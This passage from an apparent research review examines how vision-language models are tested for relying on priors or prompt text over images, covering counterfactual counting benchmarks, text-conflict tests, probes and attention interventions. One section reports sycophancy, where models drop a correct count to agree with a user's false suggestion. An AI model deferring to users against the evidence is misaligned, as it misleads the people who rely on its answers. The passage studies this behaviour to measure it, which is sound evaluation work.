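*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test that focuses on counting. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs, a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from mammals to currency symbols. Most of the counts are small, so that difficulty with counting is less likely to explain a model's errors. An image generator made both versions, and people checked every pair.

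Of the 16 models, 14 were open and two were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5). Each question in the main experiment had four options, including the true count and the usual count.

| | Ordinary pictures | Counterfactual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, accuracy | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models, average accuracy | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Models, usual answer given | correct here | 39.1% |
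| Models, other errors | 8.4% | 11.4% |

When the models answered incorrectly on counterfactual pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time (39.1 of 50.5 points). If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have given it about 33% of the time. The answer options do not explain the result either, because when the models had to supply the number themselves, their accuracy was 46.8% and their bias rate was 39.3%.

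Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the counterfactual ones right, while the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6% of them right. A ranking based on ordinary pictures would have been a poor guide to which model counts what is actually in the picture.

The usual count made up 64–67% of answers when the edit removed a part, compared with 22–36% when it added parts. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing leg may be easier to overlook. It is also more ambiguous, because a dog's fourth leg could be hidden behind another. Accuracy fell from 69% when the edited count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so difficulty with counting also affects the results. Accuracy also differed by category, at 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 82% for houses.

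Models did much better on CounterCount than on VLMBias, but this is weak evidence of progress because the two tests used different models, pictures and question formats. Many of CounterCount's edits, such as a giraffe with five heads, are also much easier to notice than one extra leg.

### Size, warnings and reasoning

In most open model families in CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on counterfactual pictures and less biased. Gemma-3 showed the opposite pattern. Vo and colleagues also found higher bias rates in larger models. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a bias rate of 67.94%, compared with 52.56% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

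The larger Qwen model had a higher bias rate mostly because it gave the usual answer where the smaller model gave some other wrong one. Its accuracy was only 2.75 points lower, while the share of other wrong answers fell from about 31% to 18%. Neither study supports a general rule that larger models rely more, or less, on their priors.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models count more carefully:

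| Change | Models | Accuracy, points | Bias rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some pictures show unrealistic counts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |

They also got a small gain by increasing the models' internal attention to the relevant parts of the picture.

Even when the models were warned that some images were digitally altered and told to count only what they saw, their average accuracy was only 53.8%. Vo and colleagues got similarly small gains on VLMBias from asking models to ignore prior knowledge (1.87 points) or to double-check their answers (2.70 points).

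The evidence on reasoning is less complete. CounterCount produced its main results, including those for both closed models, with reasoning switched off. Its reasoning experiment tested two Qwen3.5 models and two Gemma-4 models, running each once. We therefore can't assume that the 3.8-point gain it found would hold for the strongest closed models, which may use long reasoning quite differently.

On VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking. But models may also reason longer about the questions that are hardest for them, which would produce the same fall even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The bias rate kept falling as reasoning got longer, so long reasoning may lead a model away from the usual answer without leading it to the right one, much as the hint did with o4-mini.

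### Recognising the object is enough

If the words in the question trigger the usual answer, removing the subject's name should help. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal", and made similar changes for the other categories. Accuracy and bias rate hardly changed.

For the parrot edited to have four legs, a model that is given neither the picture nor the animal's name might sensibly guess four, which happens to be right. A model that answers "two" has probably used the image to recognise a bird, then given the number of legs it associates with birds instead of counting.

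"Language prior" is therefore a misleading name for this error, because the usual answer doesn't come from the question alone and the model isn't ignoring the image. "Object prior" would be more accurate. Alzahrani and colleagues go further and conclude that the knowledge must originate on the vision side. But their experiment removes the name, which tests what triggers the knowledge and not where the model acquired it. A model could recognise a parrot by sight and then recall a fact about parrots that it learned from text.

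The gain from blurring fits the same explanation, since blurring made the subject harder to recognise while the parts stayed sharp. The gain was small, perhaps because the parts often reveal the subject, as when a feathered leg suggests a bird.

VLMBias includes patterned grids, which contain no familiar object. The number of marks in each cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models could not have memorised them, and the expectation came from the rest of the picture. Even so, 43.45% of the answers about the odd cell gave the number that would fit the pattern.

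Recognising the subject of an image seems to be enough to trigger the prior, and naming the subject in the question sometimes strengthens it. When Vo and colleagues added the name, the average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell by 4.75 points. Most of this drop came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points. On animals, accuracy was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. Naming also had a modest effect with Xie and Alanwar's recoloured objects.

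A benchmark can pass both of the earlier tests and still reward this shortcut, in which a model recognises an object without examining it. A model without the picture can't tell that "this animal" is a parrot, so a blind run may give a low score, and a text-only model trained on the benchmark would have the same problem.

### Is it rational to trust the prior?

One objection to these tests is that a good observer should rely on prior knowledge. Real dogs with five legs are extremely rare, so if a photograph seems to show one, the most likely explanation may be that the extra leg is a tail, a shadow or part of another dog standing behind.

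Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. In terms of odds,

odds of five legs after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is

P(seeming to see five legs, if there are five) / P(seeming to see five legs, if there are four).

Suppose one dog photograph in 100,000 shows five legs. An observer seems to see five legs in 99% of the photographs that show five, and in 1% of those that show four. When the observer seems to see five, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the odds that the photograph really shows five are about 99 to 100,000, or roughly 1 to 1,000. The observer should answer "four", even though their perception is quite reliable. "Five" would be the better answer only if the likelihood ratio exceeded 100,000, which would require the observer to see a false fifth leg in fewer than about one in 100,000 ordinary photographs.

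The best answer changes if counterfactual pictures are common. In a test where half the dogs have five legs, the odds that a dog has five are 1 to 1 before looking and 99 to 1 afterwards, so the same observer should now answer "five". With a likelihood ratio of 99, the best answer switches when about one picture in 100 shows five legs.

The objection therefore has some merit. A model trained mostly on ordinary photographs, and given no sign that a test is unusual, may be right to discount weak visual evidence of a fifth leg, so a high bias rate doesn't by itself prove that the model is reasoning badly.

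But the defence works only if the visual evidence is weak. A clear, well-lit picture can provide very strong evidence, and a surprised observer can look again. Three independent looks, each with a likelihood ratio of 99, would have a combined ratio of about 970,000 and give odds of nearly 10 to 1 in favour of five legs. Repeated looks at the same picture are not fully independent, but counting the legs one at a time still provides more evidence than a glance.

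The warning experiment tests the objection more directly. Telling a model that some pictures are altered should make it consider an unusual count more likely, so a model with good visual evidence should change many of its answers. The models tested in CounterCount gained only 4.3 points. Either they gave the warning too little weight, had poor evidence about the counts, or had good evidence and did not use it, and none of these is a reason to trust their answers about unusual pictures.

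Average accuracy is also the wrong goal in some jobs. Suppose a camera inspects wheels that should have five bolts, and one wheel in 10,000 has a bolt missing. A system that relies on the prior and always answers "five" is right 99.99% of the time but never finds a fault, which is the purpose of the inspection. In CounterCount, models gave the usual answer most often when the edit removed a part.

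### What human performance adds

People get near-perfect scores on the counterfactual pictures, which shows that the pictures are readable. Without this human baseline, a low model score could mean that the edits were unclear or the questions had no definite answer.

Vo and colleagues' study of 78 people also shows how viewing time affects the balance between evidence and expectation. Each person saw ten animals, five of them with an extra leg:

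| Viewing time | Accuracy on edited animals | Usual answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |

When people saw the image only briefly, they also gave the usual number in about a third of cases. With more time, they mostly counted correctly, as Bayes' rule predicts for an observer whose evidence improves. Even at 0.2 seconds, people did far better than the five models, which scored 2.12% on the same task.

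The comparison between people and models in CounterCount isn't entirely fair. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which removes individual slips. Those people had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were counterfactual, so they knew that unusual counts were common, while the models had no such preparation. The human score of 97.5% is therefore good evidence about the pictures but probably overstates how well one unprepared person would do.

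The warning made the conditions more equal, but the models were still more than 40 points behind people. People's accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. A closer comparison would give the models the same ten practice pictures and compare the models' scores with those of individual people.

### Checking knowledge and perception before scoring

CounterCount reports accuracy over all its pictures, including those whose ordinary version a model got wrong. VLind-Bench, the benchmark with the sword-bearing Statue of Liberty, scores only the items on which a model passes its checks on knowledge, recognition and accepting unusual statements. Lee and colleagues define the score as

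items passed at every stage / items that reached the final stage.

Each stage uses one true and one false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so it cannot pass by always answering "true". LLaVA-1.5 7B scored zero on both the knowledge and recognition checks, so it got no final score. A simpler test might have counted its failures as reliance on priors.

The checks can change how two models compare. On the final question alone, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 20.9% and InstructBLIP 7B scored 21.0%, so they looked equally dependent on priors. Among the items on which each had passed the checks, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP scored 14.6%, which indicates that they were failing for different reasons.

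Filtering leaves each model with a different set of questions, which makes the scores harder to compare. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed the knowledge check on 59.9% of items and the unusual-statement check on 40.9% of those, so at most about a quarter of the benchmark could count towards its final score. The items it passed may also have been easier than the ones InstructBLIP passed. Evaluators should report how many items remain for each model, and also compare models on the items they all passed.

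These are old models, and GPT-4o already scored 89.8% in 2024, but open models still have the problem. In 2026, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran the final test, without the earlier checks, on nine open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged 53 to 71% of the statements correctly. Random guessing would score about 50%, and always following common sense would score 0%, so the results suggest that the models base some answers on the image, guess others, and take others from their priors.

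The recognition check covers only the statue, but a second statement could be added to test whether the model recognizes that a sword is in the picture. For counting, the equivalent check would be to show the model only the dog's edited legs and ask how many there are. A model that fails this has a problem with perception or counting, whatever its priors.

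## Setting the prompt's text against the image

A conflict test puts the wrong answer in the prompt, whereas in a counterfactual test it comes from the model's stored knowledge. Suppose a photograph shows a purple banana, but its caption describes the banana as green. A model that answers "yellow" has probably relied on its stored knowledge, while one that answers "green" has almost certainly relied on the caption. *Text dominance* is the tendency to follow the prompt's text over the image when the two conflict.

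To test whether a model follows the prompt's text over the image, the text must state the wrong answer. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. The sentence makes "volleyball" a likely completion but doesn't state that the women are playing it, so answering "volleyball" reflects the model's language prior.

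### Three sources, three answers

Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VTK-Bench*, built 300 items in which the image, the prompt's text and prior knowledge each support a different answer. Their example is a drone, which usually has four propellers. With the options A (four), B (six) and C (eight), an item of this kind has four stages:

| Stage | Image shows | Text states | Option A | Option B | Option C |
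|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability check | 4 | 4 | all sources | – | – |
| Prior check | no image | nothing | prior | – | – |
| First conflict | 8 | 6 | prior | text | image |
| Second conflict | 6 | 8 | prior | image | text |

Only items on which a model passes both checks count towards its score. The eleven open models passed on 94 to 98% of items. The table gives the share of conflicts in which seven of them followed each source:

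| Model | Image | Text | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

The prior caused more errors than the text in all eleven models, and by more than 10 points in ten of them. But Lu and colleagues always make the prior's answer option A, and swap only the image's and text's answers between B and C. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and then seem to rely on its prior every time, so a preference for the first option may explain part of the result.

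The comparison between the image's answer and the text's answer is more reliable because their positions are balanced. When Gemma-4-31B chose one of these two answers, it followed the text 2.6% of the time, compared with 69% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Another limitation is that the ability check uses an ordinary picture, so it doesn't show that a model can count eight propellers.

### Building the conflicts

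For each picture and question, an evaluator needs a text that agrees with the picture, one that contradicts it, and an irrelevant one. Without the agreeing text, a model that ignored all text would look ideal. The evaluator should also test the picture and each text alone, to confirm that each source supports the intended answer.

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,500 questions, adding text to the prompt that agreed with the image, contradicted it or was irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the agreeing and contradicting descriptions, and the irrelevant passages came from Wikipedia. The prompt warned models that the text might contain errors.

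The simplest measure is the share of all conflicts in which the model gives the text's answer. Deng and colleagues instead use the *text preference ratio*, which leaves out answers that match neither source:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers).

The text-only answer is what the model says when it receives only the text, and the image-only answer is what it says when it receives only the image. The ratio counts only questions on which these differ. If the supplied text is correct and the model's image-only answer differs from it, the model has probably misread the picture and should follow the text, so a high ratio with correct text is not a fault. On everyday photographs, Claude Haiku had a ratio of 87% with correct text and 83% with false text. The small difference shows that the model hardly distinguished true text from false.

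Several details of the prompt can change the result:

- **Order.** Phi-3.5 followed the text more when it came before the image.
- **Labels.** Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, call the inputs "Source A" and "Source B" and swap the labels between items, so that neither seems to be the main source.
- **The text's author.** Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired odd pictures with false sentences. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on 499 pictures when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences, but 68.0% on a subset of 100 when GPT-4o wrote them.
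- **Instructions.** Five of Lai and Huang's six models did *better* with false text than with no text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. The prompt with text also told models to give priority to the image, which may explain the gain. The baseline needs the same instruction.

### How often models follow false text

These are some of Deng and colleagues' results on everyday photographs, for models from around 2024:

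| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Qwen2-VL-7B lost more accuracy than Molmo-7B-D, but its text preference ratio was about half as high. The ratio doesn't capture the harm when false text leads a model to an answer that matches neither the text nor the image, so an evaluator should report the shares of answers that match the image, the text, and neither.

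The effect also depends on the task. When Deng and colleagues asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and HTML code containing a false brand name, GPT-4o's ratio was only 0.8%, but Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. Phishing sites can exploit this failure by planting false brand names to avoid detection.

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models at three levels, using odd pictures, then false text, then both. For a banana, Level 1 would be a purple one with a neutral question, and Level 2 a yellow one that the prompt calls purple. Level 3 would be a purple one that the prompt calls yellow, so the text and the model's prior that bananas are yellow both conflict with the image.

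Comparing Levels 1 and 3 shows the effect of adding a false statement to an odd picture. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell by an average of 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 9 points on open-ended ones. Only three models lost more than 10 points on the multiple-choice questions, though Wang and colleagues describe significant degradation in most models. GPT-5.1's accuracy barely changed (77.5% to 77.2%), and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 92.1% to 95.4%. Level 2 is harder to interpret because the benchmark has no matching condition with an ordinary picture and a neutral question.

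Small differences in these scores mean little. Nearly all the published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/302, which suggests about 302 questions per condition. However, the stated total of 4,026 questions over six conditions implies 671 per condition.

V-FAT also has a Visual Robustness Score, which combines accuracy A with the share of answers D that match the false or usual answer:

score = 2A(1 − D) / (A + 1 − D).

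A model with 60% accuracy scores 0.60 if all its errors match the trap and 0.75 if none do. The higher score reflects better resistance to the trap, since accuracy is the same in both cases. The formula cannot identify answers that are correct by luck, although Wang and colleagues say that the score penalises them too.

### Stronger evidence or too much trust

A model may follow the text because it gives text too much weight, or because the text is clearer evidence. A caption states the answer directly, while the model has to infer it from a picture.

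Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two causes. Let s be the logarithm of the odds that a model favours the text's answer over the image's. Their formula is

s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

Here π₀ is the model's preference when it has only the question. The evidence terms e_T and e_V measure how far the text alone and the image alone shift that preference, and the weights β_T and β_V measure how much the model relies on each when it has both. In tests on new examples with both the text and the image degraded, the formula explained 69 to 86% of the variation in four open models' preferences.

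A high rate of following text doesn't by itself show a bias towards text, because the text may provide stronger evidence than the image. With clean inputs, the text's evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text 0.675 times the weight it gave images, but the text's evidence was 2.88 times as strong, so the text had 0.675 × 2.88 = 1.94 times the image's influence.

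Weakening the image can abruptly shift a model toward the text. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the pictures given to a Qwen3 model. Its accuracy from the image alone fell from 85% to 65%, but when the image and text conflicted, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 47% to 3%. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when prompts misstate how many objects a picture contains. Models correct the prompt when there are few objects but stop as the number rises. A test that uses only clear pictures and small counts will therefore understate text dominance.

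The effect of degrading an input also varies by task. Ghosh and colleagues made either the image or the text harder to read. Given one arithmetic problem as an image and another as text, five of six models changed their preference more when the text was degraded. Given a chart and a conflicting written report, all six changed their preference more when the chart was degraded.

### Noticing the contradiction

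Most of these tests force the model to choose an answer, so they don't show whether it detected the conflict. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) measured this with 500 questions from VQA v2. Each question came with two contradictory sources: a photograph and a description, two descriptions, or two pictures. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response revealed a contradiction.

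Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, which are now old models. The models detected conflicts within one modality about 90% of the time, but conflicts between image and text as little as 3% of the time. These two figures can't describe the same model under the same prompt, because the paper gives the largest drop as 65%. The gap appeared in all of the models, and it remained when they were told to report any conflict and when they were asked directly whether the sources gave the same answer.

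Weak vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models noticed conflicts between two pictures. They also often missed conflicts between an English and a Chinese paragraph that they caught when both were in the same language. But the scoring may favour pairs of pictures, because the judge's instructions count two images that show different things as a contradiction. A model could therefore get credit just for describing each picture in turn.

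False text inside the picture causes similar problems. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographed scenes. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.9%.

### Which source should the model believe?

Always trusting the image would be a bad rule. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models with a correct document and a heavily blurred image, and the models scored 95 to 97%. Switching to the image-only answer whenever the two disagreed lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points. Declining to answer in those cases kept accuracy at 92 to 97%, but the models then answered only about half the questions.

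The right answer depends on the task, so the prompt or the scoring rules must specify whether the text or the image has authority. For example, Pan and colleagues say that a medical scan should outrank a patient's background information in a diagnosis, and that a car's view of the road should outrank a risky navigation instruction. If neither source has authority, the evaluator should reward the model for reporting the conflict. *MMPCBench* (2026) deliberately uses such questions so that a model can't resolve the contradiction by ignoring one side.

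Telling a model which source has authority helps only partly. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), an instruction to prioritize the image lowered the average error rate of 13 models on conflict tasks from 32.5% to 25.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from cases where the model rejected the false claim when asked about it separately.

Claims by the user need separate treatment because a model may agree with them to please the user, which is called sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025) gives an example in which two models correctly count three soccer players in a picture, then answer "two" when the user suggests that number. Wang and colleagues also attribute errors at V-FAT's second level to sycophancy, but a model that accepts any text in its prompt as true would make the same errors.

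An evaluator can separate text dominance from deference to the user by presenting the same false claim as a caption, as a retrieved document and as the user's opinion. If the model follows the claim equally often in all three forms, text dominance is the simpler explanation. If it follows the claim more often when it is the user's opinion, it is probably deferring to the user. The model's written reasoning may provide further evidence. For example, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for reasoning that reaches the correct answer and then switches to the user's without citing anything new in the picture.

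The effect can also depend on whether the user makes the claim with the question or after the model has answered. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which fabricated text sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so after the model had answered. In the paper's own tests, a forged document contradicts a medical model's answer while the real scan stays in the conversation. The direction of the effect differs between models.

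A user's correction can also be right about something the picture doesn't show, such as another player standing outside the frame. If the user says there was one, the model should accept that as information about the match, but still report that the picture shows three players.

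## Telling failed perception from unused perception

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the error may have one of three causes. The image encoder or connector may have lost the information about the fifth leg before it reached the language model. The language model may have received the information but not used it. Or it may have used the information, but the expectation of four legs outweighed it. All three causes produce the same answer, but they need different remedies. A better image encoder, for example, helps only if the information never reached the language model.

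| Cause | Main test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The detail never arrived | Train a probe to read it from the model's internal states | The probe fails |
| It arrived but went unused | Supply the same problem as text | The model solves the text version, and a probe finds the detail in the picture version, but changing the detail doesn't affect the model's preference |
| It was used but outweighed | Change the detail and compare how strongly the model prefers each answer | The preference moves towards the correct answer, but not far enough to change the answer |

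If amplifying the model's attention to the relevant region corrects the answer, the detail probably did arrive.

### Reading details from internal states

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a known fact from these numbers. A linear probe for a yes/no fact computes

p = σ(w · h + c),

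where h is a hidden state or an average of several, w and c are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. For the dog, a researcher would train the probe on pictures of dogs with four and five legs, then test it on pictures of other dogs. If it predicts well, information about the number of legs has reached that layer.

*CueClash* (2026) used probes to study how models judge the positions of objects in three dimensions. When the models drew maps of the scenes, the maps lost much of the information in the pictures. In both of the models probed, the hidden states contained far more of this information than the maps did, so it had reached the language model and was lost later.

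Probing a model at several points shows how far a detail gets through it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trains separate probes on the image encoder, the language model's image tokens and its text tokens. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), which studies questions about documents, also probes the last token, from which the model produces its answer. If a probe detects the fifth leg in the image tokens but not in the last token, the language model probably received that detail but didn't use it. If the detail is also in the last token and the model still answers "four", the prior may have outweighed it.

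Several mistakes can make a probe misleading:

- **Splitting pairs.** If a picture is in the training set and its edited twin is in the test set, the probe can exploit what it has learned about that scene. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about construction hazards, keeps both pictures of a pair in the same group.
- **Editing traces.** Unless the ordinary pictures have also been through the image generator, a probe may detect the editing instead of counting the legs.
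- **Probing only one entrance.** Qwen3-VL also sends image features directly to the first three layers of its language model, as *CueClash* notes. A probe on the connector's output alone would miss these.
- **Averaging too widely.** The average over hundreds of image tokens can hide a detail that occupies only a few.

A linear probe can miss a detail that the model stores in a form the probe can't read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the detail is absent. Even when a probe finds the detail, the model may not use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this the difference between information availability and causal use. To test use, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the relevant hidden states and checking whether the answer changes.

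### Supplying the same problem as text

If a model solves a problem in text but fails when the same problem is in an image, a lack of reasoning ability is unlikely to be the cause. The comparison is fair only if both versions contain the same information. Xu, Wang and colleagues built the benchmark CrossMath (2026) for such comparisons and describe it in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*. Each problem comes as text, as an image and as both together, and people checked that the versions contain the same relevant information. They conclude that how well vision-language models reason depends on whether a problem is given as text or as an image.

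A lower score on images could still come from misreading them. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) separates the two causes with a third condition, in which the model receives text extracted from the image. If A is accuracy in each condition, the total loss divides into two parts:

A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(extracted text)] + [A(extracted text) − A(image)].

The first part is the loss from reading errors, and the second is the loss from reasoning directly from the image. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original text, 88% on the extracted text and 78% on the image. Reading errors then account for only 2 of the 12 points lost. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, every model tested did worse with images, even though their scores on the extracted text showed that they could read the problems.

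*Same Content, Different Answers* uses a stricter check. It asks each model to transcribe the image in a separate run, then compares scores only on questions the model transcribed perfectly. The table shows some of its results for MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K-Symbolic (school mathematics). It also includes results from *VisTIRA* (2026) on NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, which did not use this check.

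| Questions | Model | Text | Image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, transcribed perfectly | Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 83.3% | 83.5% | −0.2 |
| MMLU, transcribed perfectly | GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 87.8% | 1.5 |
| MMLU, transcribed perfectly | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 5.0 |
| MMLU, transcribed perfectly | Phi-3.5 | 61.1% | 32.5% | 28.6 |
| GSM8K-Symbolic, transcribed perfectly | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 79.4% | 50.5% | 28.9 |
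| NuminaMath | Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.1 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.2% | 58.8% | 5.4 |
| NuminaMath | GPT-5 | 79.9% | 73.9% | 6.0 |

The gap varies widely between models and nearly disappears in some. Qwen3-VL-4B's 1.1-point gap is about nine of 814 problems, which could be chance. The gaps for Phi-3.5 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite are much too large to be chance. But a perfect transcription shows only that a model can read the image when told to transcribe it. The model may read less carefully when trying to solve the problem.

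Asking models to transcribe first and then solve raised GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU images from 87.8% to 89.0%, almost the same as its text score, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 77.0% to 71.9%.

A model can also get similar average scores across formats while solving different questions in each. On 150 puzzles made of simple equations, Qwen-2.5 (7B) scored 48.0% with text, 48.7% with images and 46.0% with a mixture. It solved 71.3% of the puzzles in at least one format, so it must have solved partly different puzzles in each. Some of this variation might also appear between two wordings of the same text, so comparing two wordings would be a useful control.

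*VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary text with text shown as an image across several kinds of question. With text shown as an image, Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. If the only problem were recognising the letters, the losses should be more alike, unless the reasoning and knowledge questions are longer or harder to read.

Most of these tests use pictures of writing, which have an exact equivalent in text, but photographs have no such equivalent. Telling a model that the dog has five legs gives away the answer to the counting question, so the text version tests only whether the model accepts an unusual fact, as one of VLind-Bench's checks does.

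The method works better when the picture is only the starting point for further reasoning. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaces the image with a black one and adds a written description. If a model fails with the original image but succeeds with the description, the problem lies in getting information from the image. If it fails with both, it may lack the reasoning ability, or the description may omit something important. MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, shifts information between text and diagram in steps. Its five versions of each problem range from a full statement in text to a diagram that contains even the question, as described in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

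### CounterCount's attention experiments

Attention is how a language model passes information between tokens. At each layer, many parallel units, called heads, give every available token a weight. A head's weights add up to 1, and a token with a larger weight contributes more to the head's output.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured the last token's attention to the counted parts in CounterCount's edited pictures, such as a parrot's four legs. They averaged over all heads and divided by the number of image tokens in the region. This attention was 35.2% higher when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher.

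This is only a correlation. Edits that are easier to notice may both draw more attention and lead to more correct answers. The models did worst on pictures with a part removed, where the edited region contains less to attend to.

The researchers therefore also changed the attention directly. A head computes a raw score z for each token and turns the scores into weights in proportion to e^z. Adding log α to a token's score multiplies its share by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the legs receive 2% of a head's attention and α is 3. Their new share is

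(3 × 0.02) / (3 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 5.8%.

In some runs, the chosen heads also attended to no image tokens outside the region. Across 14 open models, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points, and the share of answers that gave the usual count fell by 4.0 points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most (5.8 points) and Gemma-4-31B the least (0.9 points, or five of 554 pictures).

The intervention adds no new visual information, so Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models already had some of the evidence and underused it. This is reasonable for the answers that changed. But the models got about half of the edited pictures wrong before the intervention, so a gain of 3.3 points corrects only about one error in fifteen. The other errors could have any of the three causes.

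Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, which favours settings that did well by chance. They therefore call the result an upper bound, but note that a wider search might have found better settings. Choosing the setting on half of the pictures and testing it on the other half would remove this bias. Amplifying a region of the same size elsewhere in the picture would show whether the location matters.

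Even without these problems, attention weights are weak evidence of whether a model uses the image. Image tokens share information with one another and, in the early layers, with the question's tokens. An image token at the position of a dog's leg may therefore also contain information about the rest of the dog, and the last token can get visual information from the question's tokens without attending to the image. A high weight shows where a head draws information from, but not what the information is or whether it affects the answer.

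### Used but outweighed

Amplifying attention can correct an answer whether the model had neglected the leg or had given it too little weight. The decision margin, introduced earlier for yes/no questions, helps to distinguish these cases. For the dog, it is

log P("four") − log P("five").

Suppose the margin is 4 for an ordinary dog, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of "four". If the margin falls to 1 after a fifth leg is added, the odds are still almost 3 to 1 in favour of "four". The model gives the same answer, but its preference is weaker, so it used the extra leg and the prior outweighed it. If the margin stays at 4, the model either failed to perceive the leg or perceived it but didn't use it, and a probe is needed to tell which.

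Fang and colleagues looked for outweighed evidence by asking further questions about pictures like the beach scene in which women play soccer and men play volleyball. They selected cases in which a model answered wrongly from the text alone and gave the same answer after seeing the picture. In 64 to 93% of these cases, depending on the model, it correctly answered "yes" to questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?"

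This suggests that the models often perceived the right evidence and answered against it. But a model that answers "yes" to everything would also pass this check. On questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether the women are playing volleyball, the same models were right only 16 to 30% of the time, compared with 53 to 61% when the picture had corrected the initial answer. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because one of the questions restates the wrong answer the model has just given.

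Fang and colleagues also argue that more attention to the image isn't enough by itself. The volleyball is in the picture too, so attending more to the whole scene could strengthen the wrong answer as well as the right one. A model also has to connect each game to the people playing it.

### Tasks in which words are little help

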